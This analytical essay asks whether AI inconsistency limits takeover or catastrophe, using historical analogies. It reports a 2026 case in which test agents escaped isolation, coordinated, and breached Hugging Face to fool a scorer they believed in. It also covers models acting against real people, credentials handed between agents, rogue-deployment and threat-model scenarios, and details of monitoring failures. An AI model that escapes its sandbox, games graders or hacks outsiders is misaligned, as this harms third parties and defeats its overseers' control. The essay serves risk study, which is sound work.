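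The Japanese state was plainly inconsistent that autumn, with a cabinet that ordered restraint and an army that kept advancing. But Ishiwara and Itagaki kept the same motive for more than two years and carried out their plan with care, which is what a planned seizure of power requires. The disorder around them helped because it kept anyone from stopping them. The plot survived the leak because the people who heard about it only asked questions and sent a single envoy. A company that learned what its AI agents were doing mainly from the agents' own reports would be in a similar position to the cabinet, even if the reports arrived quickly.

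Japan's conquest of Manchuria is weaker evidence that an inconsistent state can keep what it conquers. The historian Louise Young describes the conquest as the start of a critical period in which Japan fought China, the Soviet Union, the United States and the British Empire. In February 1932 the new prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, wrote that he feared officers would come to expect approval for whatever they did. Three months later, officers murdered him. The puppet state in Manchuria lasted until Japan's defeat in 1945. That defeat had many causes, but a government that couldn't restrain its officers was badly placed to avoid a war it would probably lose.

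### Did the Nazi leadership follow a plan?

Historians of Nazi Germany have argued for decades about how much planning lay behind the regime's crimes, above all the murder of about six million Jews. They agree that the killing was deliberate but disagree about whether Hitler had intended it from the start. Systematic mass murder began in 1941, when Germany already controlled much of Europe, so the debate is more about how the regime used its power than how it gained it.

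Intentionalists hold that Hitler worked in stages towards a long-standing aim. Lucy Dawidowicz, in *The War Against the Jews* (1975), traced the idea of extermination to the end of the First World War. Intentionalists also cite a January 1939 speech in which Hitler predicted that another world war would lead to the annihilation of the Jews in Europe. But until 1940 German officials worked hard to force Jews to emigrate, and even drew up a plan to deport them to Madagascar. Intentionalists can reply that Hitler was waiting for an opportunity.

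Functionalist historians such as Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen looked instead at how the Nazi regime worked. Ministries, party offices and the SS had overlapping responsibilities, and Hitler often left their disputes unsettled. Mommsen called the result "cumulative radicalization". Rival officials tried to gain influence by proposing harsher measures, and those measures created problems that other officials used to justify worse ones.

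In occupied Poland, for example, the Germans forced Jews into crowded ghettos and gave them too little food. In July 1941 Rolf-Heinz Höppner, an SS officer in the city of Posen, wrote to Adolf Eichmann in Berlin that there might not be enough food that winter for all the Jews in the region, a shortage the occupiers themselves had created. He suggested considering whether to kill those who couldn't work. That December the SS began gassing Jews at Chełmno, in the same region.

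Taken alone, this account can understate Hitler's role. His biographer Ian Kershaw explained how Hitler could be essential without giving detailed orders. Kershaw borrowed a phrase from Werner Willikens, an agriculture official, who said in a 1934 speech that everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer" along the lines Hitler would wish. People who wanted promotion, money or Hitler's approval guessed what he wanted and competed to provide it. His hatreds were well known, so their guesses tended to be similar.

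Most historians now hold a position between the two original camps. Christopher Browning, in *The Origins of the Final Solution* (2004), argued that Hitler made the crucial decisions in stages during 1941, while officials in the occupied territories pressed for more radical measures and tried them out. Peter Longerich also emphasizes the constant exchange between Berlin and local officials. Historians still disagree about when the decisive step came. Browning places it in the summer and autumn of 1941, while Christian Gerlach has argued for December.

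If this middle view is right, rival agencies that share a direction can do extreme harm without a detailed blueprint. The evidence does not show that a regime without any common purpose could have done the same. The agencies agreed on persecuting the Jews and competed over who would do it and how, and Hitler could overrule any of them. Murder across a continent also took coordination, and in January 1942 senior officials from several ministries and the SS met at Wannsee, outside Berlin, to organize the deportations. Where people in authority worked against the policy, it killed far fewer people. Most Jews in Denmark escaped to Sweden in 1943 after a German diplomat leaked the date of the planned arrests and many Danes helped them flee.

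AI agents could do harm in a similar way if training had given them all the same dangerous tendency. They might disagree about methods and compete for computing power while adding to the same damage. Agents whose aims had nothing in common would be more likely to get in one another's way.

### Coherent members and strong rivals

Organizations are made up of people, who are already fairly coherent as individuals. Ishiwara, for example, could remember his plans from one day to the next, and he still wanted the same thing a year later. Salaries, ranks and written records also help keep people working on a task after they lose interest in it. The history of companies and states is therefore good evidence that a group can manage without agreed goals if each member can stick to a plan, but it is poor evidence about a single AI that forgets its plan halfway through a session. The closest AI parallel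 to these groups is a large number of agents that are each reliable at their own work but have different aims.

Even there the parallel is imperfect, because copies of one model may make the same errors. They might agree on a plan more easily than the Japanese cabinet and army did, but they might also all overlook the same flaw in it.

The organizations people remember are mostly the ones that survived. A furniture company that changed its plans every three months might go bankrupt in its first year, and nobody would write its history. Established companies can survive more inconsistency because they have more resources to spare. This suggests that inconsistency is a greater obstacle to an AI that starts with few resources than to one that people have already put in charge of a large budget.

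Other countries limited which conquests inconsistent states could keep. In September 1919 the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio and a group of disgruntled Italian soldiers seized Fiume, a port on the Adriatic, against orders from Rome. As in Manchuria, soldiers had taken territory without their government's approval, and many people at home were delighted. But Italy owed its wartime allies $3.5 billion, and according to Anderson, they refused to accept the conquest. In November 1920 the Italian government signed a treaty that made Fiume a free state. Anderson thinks the most important difference between the two cases was the danger the government faced from other countries if it kept the territory.

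### Why haven't corporations taken over?

Grace challenges the classic argument for AI risk by replacing "AI systems" with "corporations" and leaving the rest almost unchanged. Corporations pursue goals, and their members can together do things far beyond any individual's ability. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goals, and one that cares only about revenue may be useful for a while and then do serious harm. The argument then implies that corporations will take control of the future, with disastrous results.

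Few people believe this about corporations, so Grace concludes that the original argument proves too much. Corporations do seek power and cause real problems, but people and other organizations have kept those problems somewhat under control. She considers three possible reasons for the difference: corporations consist of humans who can restrain them, they are not smart enough, or they are not coherent enough. If any of these is the real reason, people who make the argument about AI need to include it and show that it does not apply to AI.

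The reason corporations have been safe matters for judging how dangerous an incoherent AI would be. If their incoherence has kept them safe, an equally incoherent AI might be safe too. But if they have been safe because they need people's cooperation, an AI that didn't need it could be just as incoherent and much more dangerous.

The English East India Company is evidence for the second explanation. It began as a trading company in 1600, and by the 1850s it governed most of India, either directly or through dependent rulers. The directors in London often objected to wars because of the cost, and in 1784 Parliament declared that conquest in India was contrary to the nation's wishes, but the company's governors in India kept conquering territory. Anderson lists their annexations of Sind in 1843 and the Punjab in 1849 among his inadvertent cases. This incoherence did not stop the company from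 ruling most of India. It lost power because it depended on the British state for its charter and for military support. After a major rebellion in 1857, Parliament transferred the company's powers to the Crown.

Grace's claim that people have kept corporations under control is true of humanity as a whole, but it wasn't true of the people of Bengal in 1800, when the East India Company ruled them. The company never threatened everyone at once, and the British state was strong enough to dissolve it. Whether people could shut down an AI depends on how capable it is and how much it still needs them.

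Defenders of the original argument can reply that AI systems may differ from corporations in both respects. A commenter on Grace's essay argued that AIs think and communicate faster than people, so they would coordinate better with one another than with humans. AIs could also replace many of the employees who might refuse an order or report a crime. Suppose a criminal plan needs 50 employees, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 8 percent. If AI agents that never reported anything did the work of 45 of these employees, the chance would rise to 77 percent.

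For now, AI systems depend on people for electricity, computer chips and repairs. Grace adds that they may have no right to own property, and that their earnings would go to their owners. Corporations can own property, sign contracts and hire people, while an AI would have to do these things through humans or by deception. The reply therefore becomes stronger as people hand over more work and authority. The record of corporations is fairly good evidence about AI systems that need human cooperation at every step, but it offers little reassurance about systems that can do without it.

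AI agents might also be worse than people at keeping a secret. If a plan took 1,000 separate runs and each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be over 99 percent. Inconsistency across runs would then protect people if someone read the warning and acted on it in time. The Foreign Ministry in Tokyo was warned two weeks before the attack on Mukden, but the attack still took place.

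## Is consistency over a short time or in one field enough?

Ishiwara and Itagaki pursued the same aim for more than two years, but the lieutenant who set off the explosion near Mukden only had to stick to the plan for an evening. If an AI could do great harm by staying consistent for an evening, the inconsistency of today's models would offer little protection.

The argument that brief consistency is enough is that some harmful acts take little time. An AI that disables a hospital network in three hours has to keep that goal for only three hours. The damage remains even if the AI has a different goal the next day, and its views on every other subject can contradict one another throughout. If an AI had a 2 percent chance of dropping its goal in any given hour, it would keep the goal through a three-hour attack 94 percent of the time, but for a whole month less than once in a million attempts.

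The same figures also support the opposite argument, that consistency over a short time or in one field is not enough for takeover. Keeping power against opposition can take years, so an AI would need motives that reach that far ahead, as in Carlsmith's condition on time horizons. It would also need competence in many fields, such as military force, banking and electricity supply.

Each argument is sound for the kind of harm it describes. They conflict only if short, narrow acts can add up to lasting power. The incidents of summer 2026 provide some evidence about both the acts themselves and whether they can add up in this way.

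### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a target program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of them found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

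The fullest account of the agents' behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of this material. Their counts of motives are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes in its analysis and was one of the two models involved in the attack.

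Most of the agents wanted to learn how they would be scored, rather than to steal the answers. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about the test, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. So they set out to fool the scorer, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how it worked. METR classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records.

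Hundreds of agents attacked a company for days to get around a rule that nobody was enforcing. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the transcript review they were trying to avoid, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

They still got far into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

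### Which kinds of coherence did the agents have?

| Kind of coherence | Where the agents had it | Where they lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Nearly all the attackers that METR classified wanted information about the scorer | They broke into servers but refused to send an unwanted email |
| World model | They understood the software they attacked | They believed in a check that did not exist |
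| Execution | They completed many parts of projects that lasted for days | Some crashed their own runs or went back on promises |
| Over time | New agents took over projects from agents that were about to stop | They had no plan for keeping their access to Hugging Face |
| Across runs | Over 90 percent of the agents already active on the board soon joined the attack | At least one refused, and some overwrote one another's work |

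The agents' agreement depended heavily on their situation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and most never used the main message board. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined. Many knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A developer who tested the same models individually, on tasks they could solve, might not have seen this behavior.

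The agents' scruples were uneven. One agent found that it could send email from a computer the agents had broken into, and it asked the board whether to send a researcher a polite request for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The first agent obeyed, which blocked that route but left the others open. The objector was named in the messages as 38148c, the same name as the agent that had found the first working Hugging Face credentials. These preferences aren't necessarily circular, since training may have given the model a firm rule about contacting strangers and a weak one about breaking into servers.

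Individual agents also wavered. The agent that first suggested a risky way to learn about the scorer set it up on its own task, then deleted it minutes before finishing because the agent could have lost its score. Other agents had already taken up the idea. Another agent promised to risk its task in an experiment for the group, then tried to put this off for two hours. It seems to have gone ahead after a third agent urged it to keep its promise. In a large group, a project can continue even if one agent fails to follow through.

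No single agent had to keep the project going either. The agent that founded the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with a much larger budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. It took up the project readily because it ran on the same kind of model and was stuck on the same impossible task. The project thus continued through consistency across runs, where a human conspirator would have needed consistency over time.

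The agents were much worse at keeping what they had gained. Early on July 12, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended them. The next day, Hugging Face locked out the rest. One of these agents guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. This fits the argument that keeping power requires longer-term goals than these agents had, since they wanted access only as a means to a score. The lockout isn't a clean test of that argument, though, because the main coordinators had already stopped running.

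### Shorter acts by separate agents

Other incidents that summer involved less coordination. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a growing number of such disclosures, in which models acted against outside people and services while trying to complete security tests.

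The UK AI Security Institute reported one of these cases in detail. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Scientific American, both of Sol's actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 averaged about two actions per run in the other nine.

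Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 percent, but this average covers seven models that behaved very differently. If each had made the same number of runs, Mythos 5 would have misbehaved in about half of its own. A low average can therefore hide a model that misbehaves quite consistently.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer of a software project in a series of steps that AISI considered potentially deceptive. The maintainer rejected the model's code. As far as AISI knows, none of the 19 actions caused harm. AISI's technical paper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, also leaves open how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

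In these runs, a single session and a security task were enough for agents to act against outsiders, without a message board or a lasting aim. But one person's refusal defeated the most persistent agent, whereas the agents at Hugging Face could share whatever worked. The comparison is imperfect because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they had no isolation to overcome. The incidents are good evidence that an AI can attack real targets even if it is consistent only briefly and in one field. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because none is known to have come near the damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

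### Could an AI that wants only a high score help with a takeover?

Much of this behavior resembles that of a short-horizon reward seeker, an AI that wants only a high score on its current task. The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen uses "fitness-seeking" for this and related misaligned motives centered on doing well in training and evaluations. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, May 2026), he judged that the misalignment of current models was "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

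Mallen considers such AIs notably safer in many ways than schemers, which cooperate with their developers only until they can gain lasting power. A reply in the discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the same comparison, arguing that a fitness-seeker would probably behave in deployment much as it did in training, and that its unwanted preferences are likely to be limited in both time and resources. An AI that cares about nothing after its task ends at six o'clock would gain nothing from controlling the world at seven. It would also take little to satisfy. Since developers control the score, they could offer full marks to any agent that reported a plot.

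An AI that cares only about a short task could still be dangerous, for several reasons. One is that the grade may come long after the work. A company that wants good long-term planning may grade an hour's work by its results a year later. An AI that wanted only a high grade for that hour would then care about the whole year, and about anyone who might change the grade.

A small additional motive could also matter. Suppose an AI cares almost entirely about its score and very slightly about having influence later. If two ways of finishing a task would both earn full marks, but one also leaves the AI a hidden account on the company's computers, the slight motive decides which one it chooses. In *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, January 2026), Mallen compares the takeover risk from several idealized kinds of fitness-seeker and notes how much a slight desire for long-term power would change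 the outcome for each.

He also suggests, more speculatively, that a fitness-seeker that cares about rewards in the distant future might expect later AIs to take over and reward whoever had helped them, and so might behave like a schemer. This would take a good deal of coherence, because the AI would have to act on a chain of guesses about what systems that don't exist yet would do and whether they would reward it. This route seems less likely than late grading.

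A more ordinary danger is that someone else supplies the long-term aim. Of the 100 agents METR classified, 25 joined the attack at least partly because another agent assigned them work or because of a division of labor. A schemer could recruit agents that had no interest in its larger plan by offering them useful tricks in return for help. Mallen expects much of the risk from fitness-seekers to come from something other than a direct seizure of power. For example, a company might ask them to check whether its next model is safe, and they might write whatever report would get the best grade.

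The agents at Hugging Face were not pure reward seekers. A pure reward seeker wouldn't give up its chance of a high score to help another agent, but several of these agents ended their runs to gather information for the rest. Some believed they had nothing to lose, because they had already seen the flag in a way they thought would disqualify them. One that still had a very large budget reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed to sacrifice its run. Others described helping their peers as worthwhile in itself. One researcher pointed out to METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to work together in certain cases.

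This willingness to help weakens the argument from short horizons. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to leave anything behind when its run ends, but an agent that also cares about its peers does. A short-horizon reward seeker is unlikely to plan a takeover, but it could do serious damage within a task, and a slight attachment to other agents could make it useful to a plan that continues after it stops running.

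### What would an attack in one field require?

A cyberattack suits an AI that is consistent only for short periods. The whole attack can take place on computers, where an agent can quickly check and repeat its steps, and copies can try different approaches at once. At Hugging Face, many agents failed for every one that found something, but hundreds could soon use a single discovery. The agents were mistaken about the scorer, but that did not protect Hugging Face.

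But people can often repair such damage. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt the systems its agents had compromised. To kill many people, a cyberattack would have to disrupt physical systems that people depend on, such as electricity or hospital equipment, and keep them from working until people died. That could take more persistence than the break-in, because engineers would be trying to restore service.

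A biological attack would require consistency over a long time and in more than one field. Physical work is slow, mistakes may stay hidden for days or weeks, and a failed attempt uses up materials that someone has to replace. If the AI deceived the people it relied on, it would have to keep the stories it told them consistent with one another, perhaps for months. The science may be a narrow field, but the AI would also have to be consistent in dealing with suppliers, staff and officials. Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological weapons show how much can go wrong even for a group with money and people.

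Once the attack has begun, however, a cyberattack usually requires the AI to stay consistent for longer than a biological attack does. A contagious disease spreads without any further decisions by whoever released it, so the AI could lose interest the same day. An intruder in a computer network usually has to keep responding to the defenders.

A person could also provide the consistency that an AI lacks. Someone who had spent years wanting to carry out an attack might need an AI's help with only a few difficult problems, each in a separate session. If the AI helped because the person asked, that would be misuse, but a misaligned AI might volunteer the help. Either way, the AI would have to be accurate for an hour at a time, while the person remembered the plan. An AI acting alone would probably need less consistency for a damaging cyberattack than for a biological attack, although the biological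 attack could do far more harm once it had begun.

### How could short acts add up?

Short-lived agents can build up power if each one leaves something the next can use. It might leave resources, such as money or passwords, or records, such as notes, tools and warnings about what failed. It might also leave a running copy of itself, which would be the most dangerous of the three because it could keep acting without waiting to be found. According to Scientific American, some agents in AISI's test left accounts and materials that later agents could have reused.

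OpenAI's technical report describes a chain of this kind that lasted for just over ten weeks:

1. On May 8, during training, an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet and happened to leave a file in a software store that many agents shared.
2. On May 12, another agent left a note there asking for a file it needed. Others found such notes the next day, and a message board grew out of them.
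3. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the store. Their heavy use of it caused an outage on July 4.
4. OpenAI switched to an empty store, which wiped the messages, and restarted its tests on July 7. By the next evening, agents were leaving messages again.
5. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access.

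No agent planned this sequence. It continued after the messages were wiped, likely in part because OpenAI had trained its research model during the weeks when the earlier board existed. The model could have learned to look for other agents even though their notes were gone. The events of July 19 show that leftovers can also pass from one model to another.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks that a chain like this could end in takeover. She wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) in a personal capacity. In it, she compared the incident with the cheating publicly known six months earlier and felt that it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that agents will probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment (a group of AIs that keeps running inside an AI company without permission) within another six months. The group could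 draw in newer, more capable models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gain control as the company handed over more of its work.

Cotra's scenario answers part of the argument that holding power takes long-term aims. If each generation of agents recruits the next, the group can hold power for years even though no member lasts longer than a week. But each generation would still have to try to keep the deployment going. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and they rarely tried to hide from people. Cotra acknowledges that they weren't pursuing a long-term plan, though she thinks they could easily have deceived people if they had focused on it. The incidents are strong evidence that agents can pass tools and access to one another, even across different models. The evidence that they can pass on a shared aim comes mostly from copies of one model in the same situation. Her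 50 percent is best read as a judgment about how far agents' motives and cooperation have moved, since what remains includes gaining control of things that people would fight to keep.

Whether a chain grows or dies out depends on *R*, the average number of later agents that take up the project from each agent. If *R* is below 1, a chain that starts with one agent will involve 1/(1 − *R*) agents on average before it ends, which is five agents when *R* is 0.8. If *R* is above 1, the chain may never end by itself. With an *R* of 2, and random variation around that average, about 80 percent of chains would keep growing. If developers blocked 60 percent of handovers, *R* would fall from 2 to 0.8, and every chain would eventually die out.

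This is the same calculation used for epidemics, and it leaves out two features of the Hugging Face case. One well-placed coordinator can recruit hundreds of agents, so the average may depend on a few coordinators. A password or a set of notes can also sit unused for months and then start a new chain, so these remain dangerous even when nobody has seen a rogue agent for a while.

A later agent can continue the chain only if it finds what an earlier one left, is able to use it, and wants to. Developers can keep agents from finding it by giving each run its own storage and deleting that storage afterwards. They can make stolen access useless by replacing passwords and keys, which is how Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. They can weaken the motive by removing impossible tasks from their tests and not rewarding a model in training for work it did with unauthorized help. On July 25,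 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it.

People also have to recognize the chain when they see it. On June 27, two weeks before agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the message board the agents were then using. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. By the time OpenAI responded fully, on July 20, it had to disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts they had created.

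## Can catastrophe happen with no consistent goal behind it?

The agents at Hugging Face shared an aim for a few days, but an AI could also do great damage without steadily aiming at anything. In an example from Hägele and colleagues, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They forecast from their measurements of scattered errors that AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents like this, but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

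The forecast is about how AIs will fail, and it doesn't limit how much damage they could do. Industrial accidents can be enormous. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1975, the Banqiao dam and dozens of other dams in China collapsed during a typhoon, and the flooding killed about 26,000 people by the official estimate. Both disasters met OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If the forecast is right, it is a reason to worry less about AI takeover, but a much weaker reason to worry less about mass death.

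### What determines the size of an accident?

Whether an AI with no consistent goal could cause a catastrophe depends partly on how much authority it has. Real nuclear plants have separate safety systems that shut the reactor down automatically, so a distracted operator should not be able to cause a meltdown alone. For the AI in the example to cause one, it would need control of those systems too, or they would have to fail at the same time.

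Speed matters because it determines how much goes wrong before anyone can intervene. If someone notices the problem after an hour, an AI that sends one wrong payment a minute will have sent 60, while one that sends 1,000 a second will have sent 3.6 million. Links between systems matter because one system's error can become another's input.

The last factor is whether many copies fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a copy of the same AI to set drug doses, and each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of failing badly on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one hospital a day will have a problem, but ten or more will have one on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. If every copy fails on the same unusual input, the average is still one a day, but all 1,000 hospitals will have a problem on the same day about once every three years.

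Inconsistency across runs tends to keep this kind of accident small, because random errors rarely coincide. But Hägele and colleagues also cite research suggesting that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Even purely random errors can cause a disaster if a single copy has enough authority.

### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, an investment firm set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's algorithm sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

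This rule works well if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But that afternoon, high-speed trading programs were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would sell 900 in the next. If the programs passed the same contracts around faster and volume rose to 50,000, the algorithm would sell 4,500, even though nobody new wanted to buy.

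The fall spread from these contracts to shares. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, dropped to a quarter of their morning level. The Dow Jones index was briefly down about 9 percent, and a few shares sold for a penny.

At 2:45:28, about 13 minutes after the algorithm started selling, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices had recovered by around three o'clock. The exchanges later canceled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

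The algorithm behaved the same way throughout. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold most of the rest by 2:51, while prices were rising. The crash therefore depended heavily on how other traders and programs reacted to the selling. Prosecutors later argued that fake orders from a British trader, Navinder Sarao, had also contributed.

### The NotPetya malware of 2017

On June 27, 2017, attackers deliberately released the malware NotPetya by hiding it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine also used the program, and NotPetya could spread from a single computer through a company's worldwide network. It exploited a flaw in Windows and reused passwords found in the computer's memory, which often gave it administrator access to other machines.

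The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. That is ten times the dollar figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk, although much of the loss came from interrupted business rather than damaged property. It is far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

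NotPetya did most of its damage within hours, though repairs took weeks. It had no central off switch. Within about an hour of infecting a computer, it restarted and locked the machine, which could then no longer spread it. It searched mainly for machines on the same network, so companies could protect uninfected machines by disconnecting them. A week later, Ukrainian police seized servers belonging to the accounting program's maker to prevent another attack.

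These two cases show that software can do billions of dollars of damage, or briefly throw a stock market into chaos, without any goal of its own. They are weaker evidence about erratic AI, because neither program was erratic. The selling algorithm followed one rule for almost 20 minutes, and every copy of NotPetya followed the same instructions. Neither program had a world model it could have used to detect when its instructions no longer made sense, or when it had spread beyond its targets.

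### Losing control to good scores

Accidents like these end when people stop the program. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described how people might lose control for good without one AI ever plotting against them. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) has two parts, and the first goes roughly like this:

1. People train AIs by trial and error to improve whatever they can easily measure, such as the number of reported crimes.
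2. What they really want, such as safety from crime, is harder to measure.
3. As the AIs improve, they find ways to raise the score that do nothing for the real aim, or even harm it.
4. People correct the measures for a while, but eventually society becomes too complicated for them to do this without AIs, which also pursue measurable targets.
5. Attempts at large-scale reform then meet resistance from millions of systems whose scores would suffer.

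Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 800 of them. Preventing 100 burglaries would cut reports by about 80, while making the report form much longer might cut them by 300. An AI that the city rewards for fewer reports would choose the longer form.

The AIs in this account don't need a plan for the world, and their targets can conflict. But each has to keep improving its own score, and the scores have to stay wrong in similar ways for years. If the city changed what it measured every month, the AI would have little time to learn how to exploit any one measure.

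In a discussion of *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that society would stay in this intermediate state. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AIs would use them to undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano agreed that the first stage could be brief, but he focused on it because he thought it was people's last chance to change course.

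The second part of the essay concerns influence-seeking patterns, which are ways of behaving that tend to expand their own influence, like those of corrupt bureaucracies and companies obsessed with growth. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. An AI that seeks influence has a reason to score well, because people give successful AIs more work and authority. Training could therefore keep such an AI without anyone intending it.

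This is a selection argument, so it requires only that some AIs, not most, seek influence persistently enough for training or the market to favor them. An AI that sought influence one day and gave it away the next would gain little. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He noted that it might instead settle on roughly right behavior before an AI became sophisticated enough to seek influence.

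### Why many systems might fail at once

In Christiano's essay, the final failure comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong, and the disruption puts others in situations unlike those they were trained on, so they fail too. This might look like an ordinary breakdown, except that people would afterwards face many sophisticated influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

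Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, explained in more detail why the failures might coincide. He imagined a world in which AIs run factories, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. If one AI misbehaves, the others stop it or alert people, but if enough of them misbehave together, nobody is left to stop them. Each AI might therefore behave well until it expects the others to join a takeover, and then join too.

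The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied a similar pattern in riots in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a version of his example with 100 AIs, the first stops obeying people whatever the others do, the second stops once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on until all 100 have stopped. Now suppose the second AI waits for two others instead of one. Then only the first stops obeying. But if a war makes every AI willing to act with one fewer companion, all 100 stop. Testing the AIs one at a time would reveal hardly any difference between the safe group and the dangerous one.

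This route requires more coherence than an accident does. Each AI needs a lasting preference for escaping human control, patience while the odds are poor, and a fairly accurate idea of what the others will do. The AIs might share this preference because developers trained them in similar ways, and they don't need a leader or an agreed plan. Christiano called his conclusions somewhat speculative and put their likelihood in the tens of percent.

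More impulsive AIs would give people a warning. Christiano pointed out that an AI that only wanted to control a computer for the next 30 seconds would cause small, local failures, which would be excellent evidence of the problem. But he worried about developers responding by training AIs not to repeat each failure. The AIs might then learn to behave well, or to misbehave only when the result is too big for anyone to correct.

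### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a risk that doesn't require influence-seeking AIs. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. If AI removes that dependence, people could lose their influence even if each AI follows its instructions.

About 60 percent of American national income pays for human labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, mostly from work. If AIs did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make things for them.

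Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can be less attentive to its citizens. Automating the police and army would also remove the chance that officers or soldiers disobey a cruel order.

In culture, they argue, beliefs that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities. AIs could keep such beliefs alive and spread them, no matter how much those beliefs harmed people.

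Each change can make the others harder to resist. For example, people who lost their jobs might ask the government to share out the income from AI. They would then rely on the government for income at a time when it no longer needed their taxes.

Competition provides the steady pressure. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from companies that keep people in charge and grow by 3 percent a year, and half from companies that hand their decisions to AI and grow by 10 percent. After 30 years, the AI-run companies would produce 88 percent of the output, even if no company changed its policy. If the two groups swapped growth rates every year, their shares would hardly change.

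The AIs also have to be good enough at ordinary work to give companies that advantage. If an AI kept abandoning tasks, its employer would lose money and go back to hiring people. Gradual disempowerment therefore requires considerable execution coherence, but it doesn't require any AI to seek power or keep the same goal from one day to the next.

The argument is persuasive about the direction of the pressure but less persuasive about the final outcome. Governments could tax AI companies or reserve some decisions for people, although Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to discourage this. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes accounts of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause would leave time to change the rules while institutions still needed people.

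### Can people repair the system between accidents?

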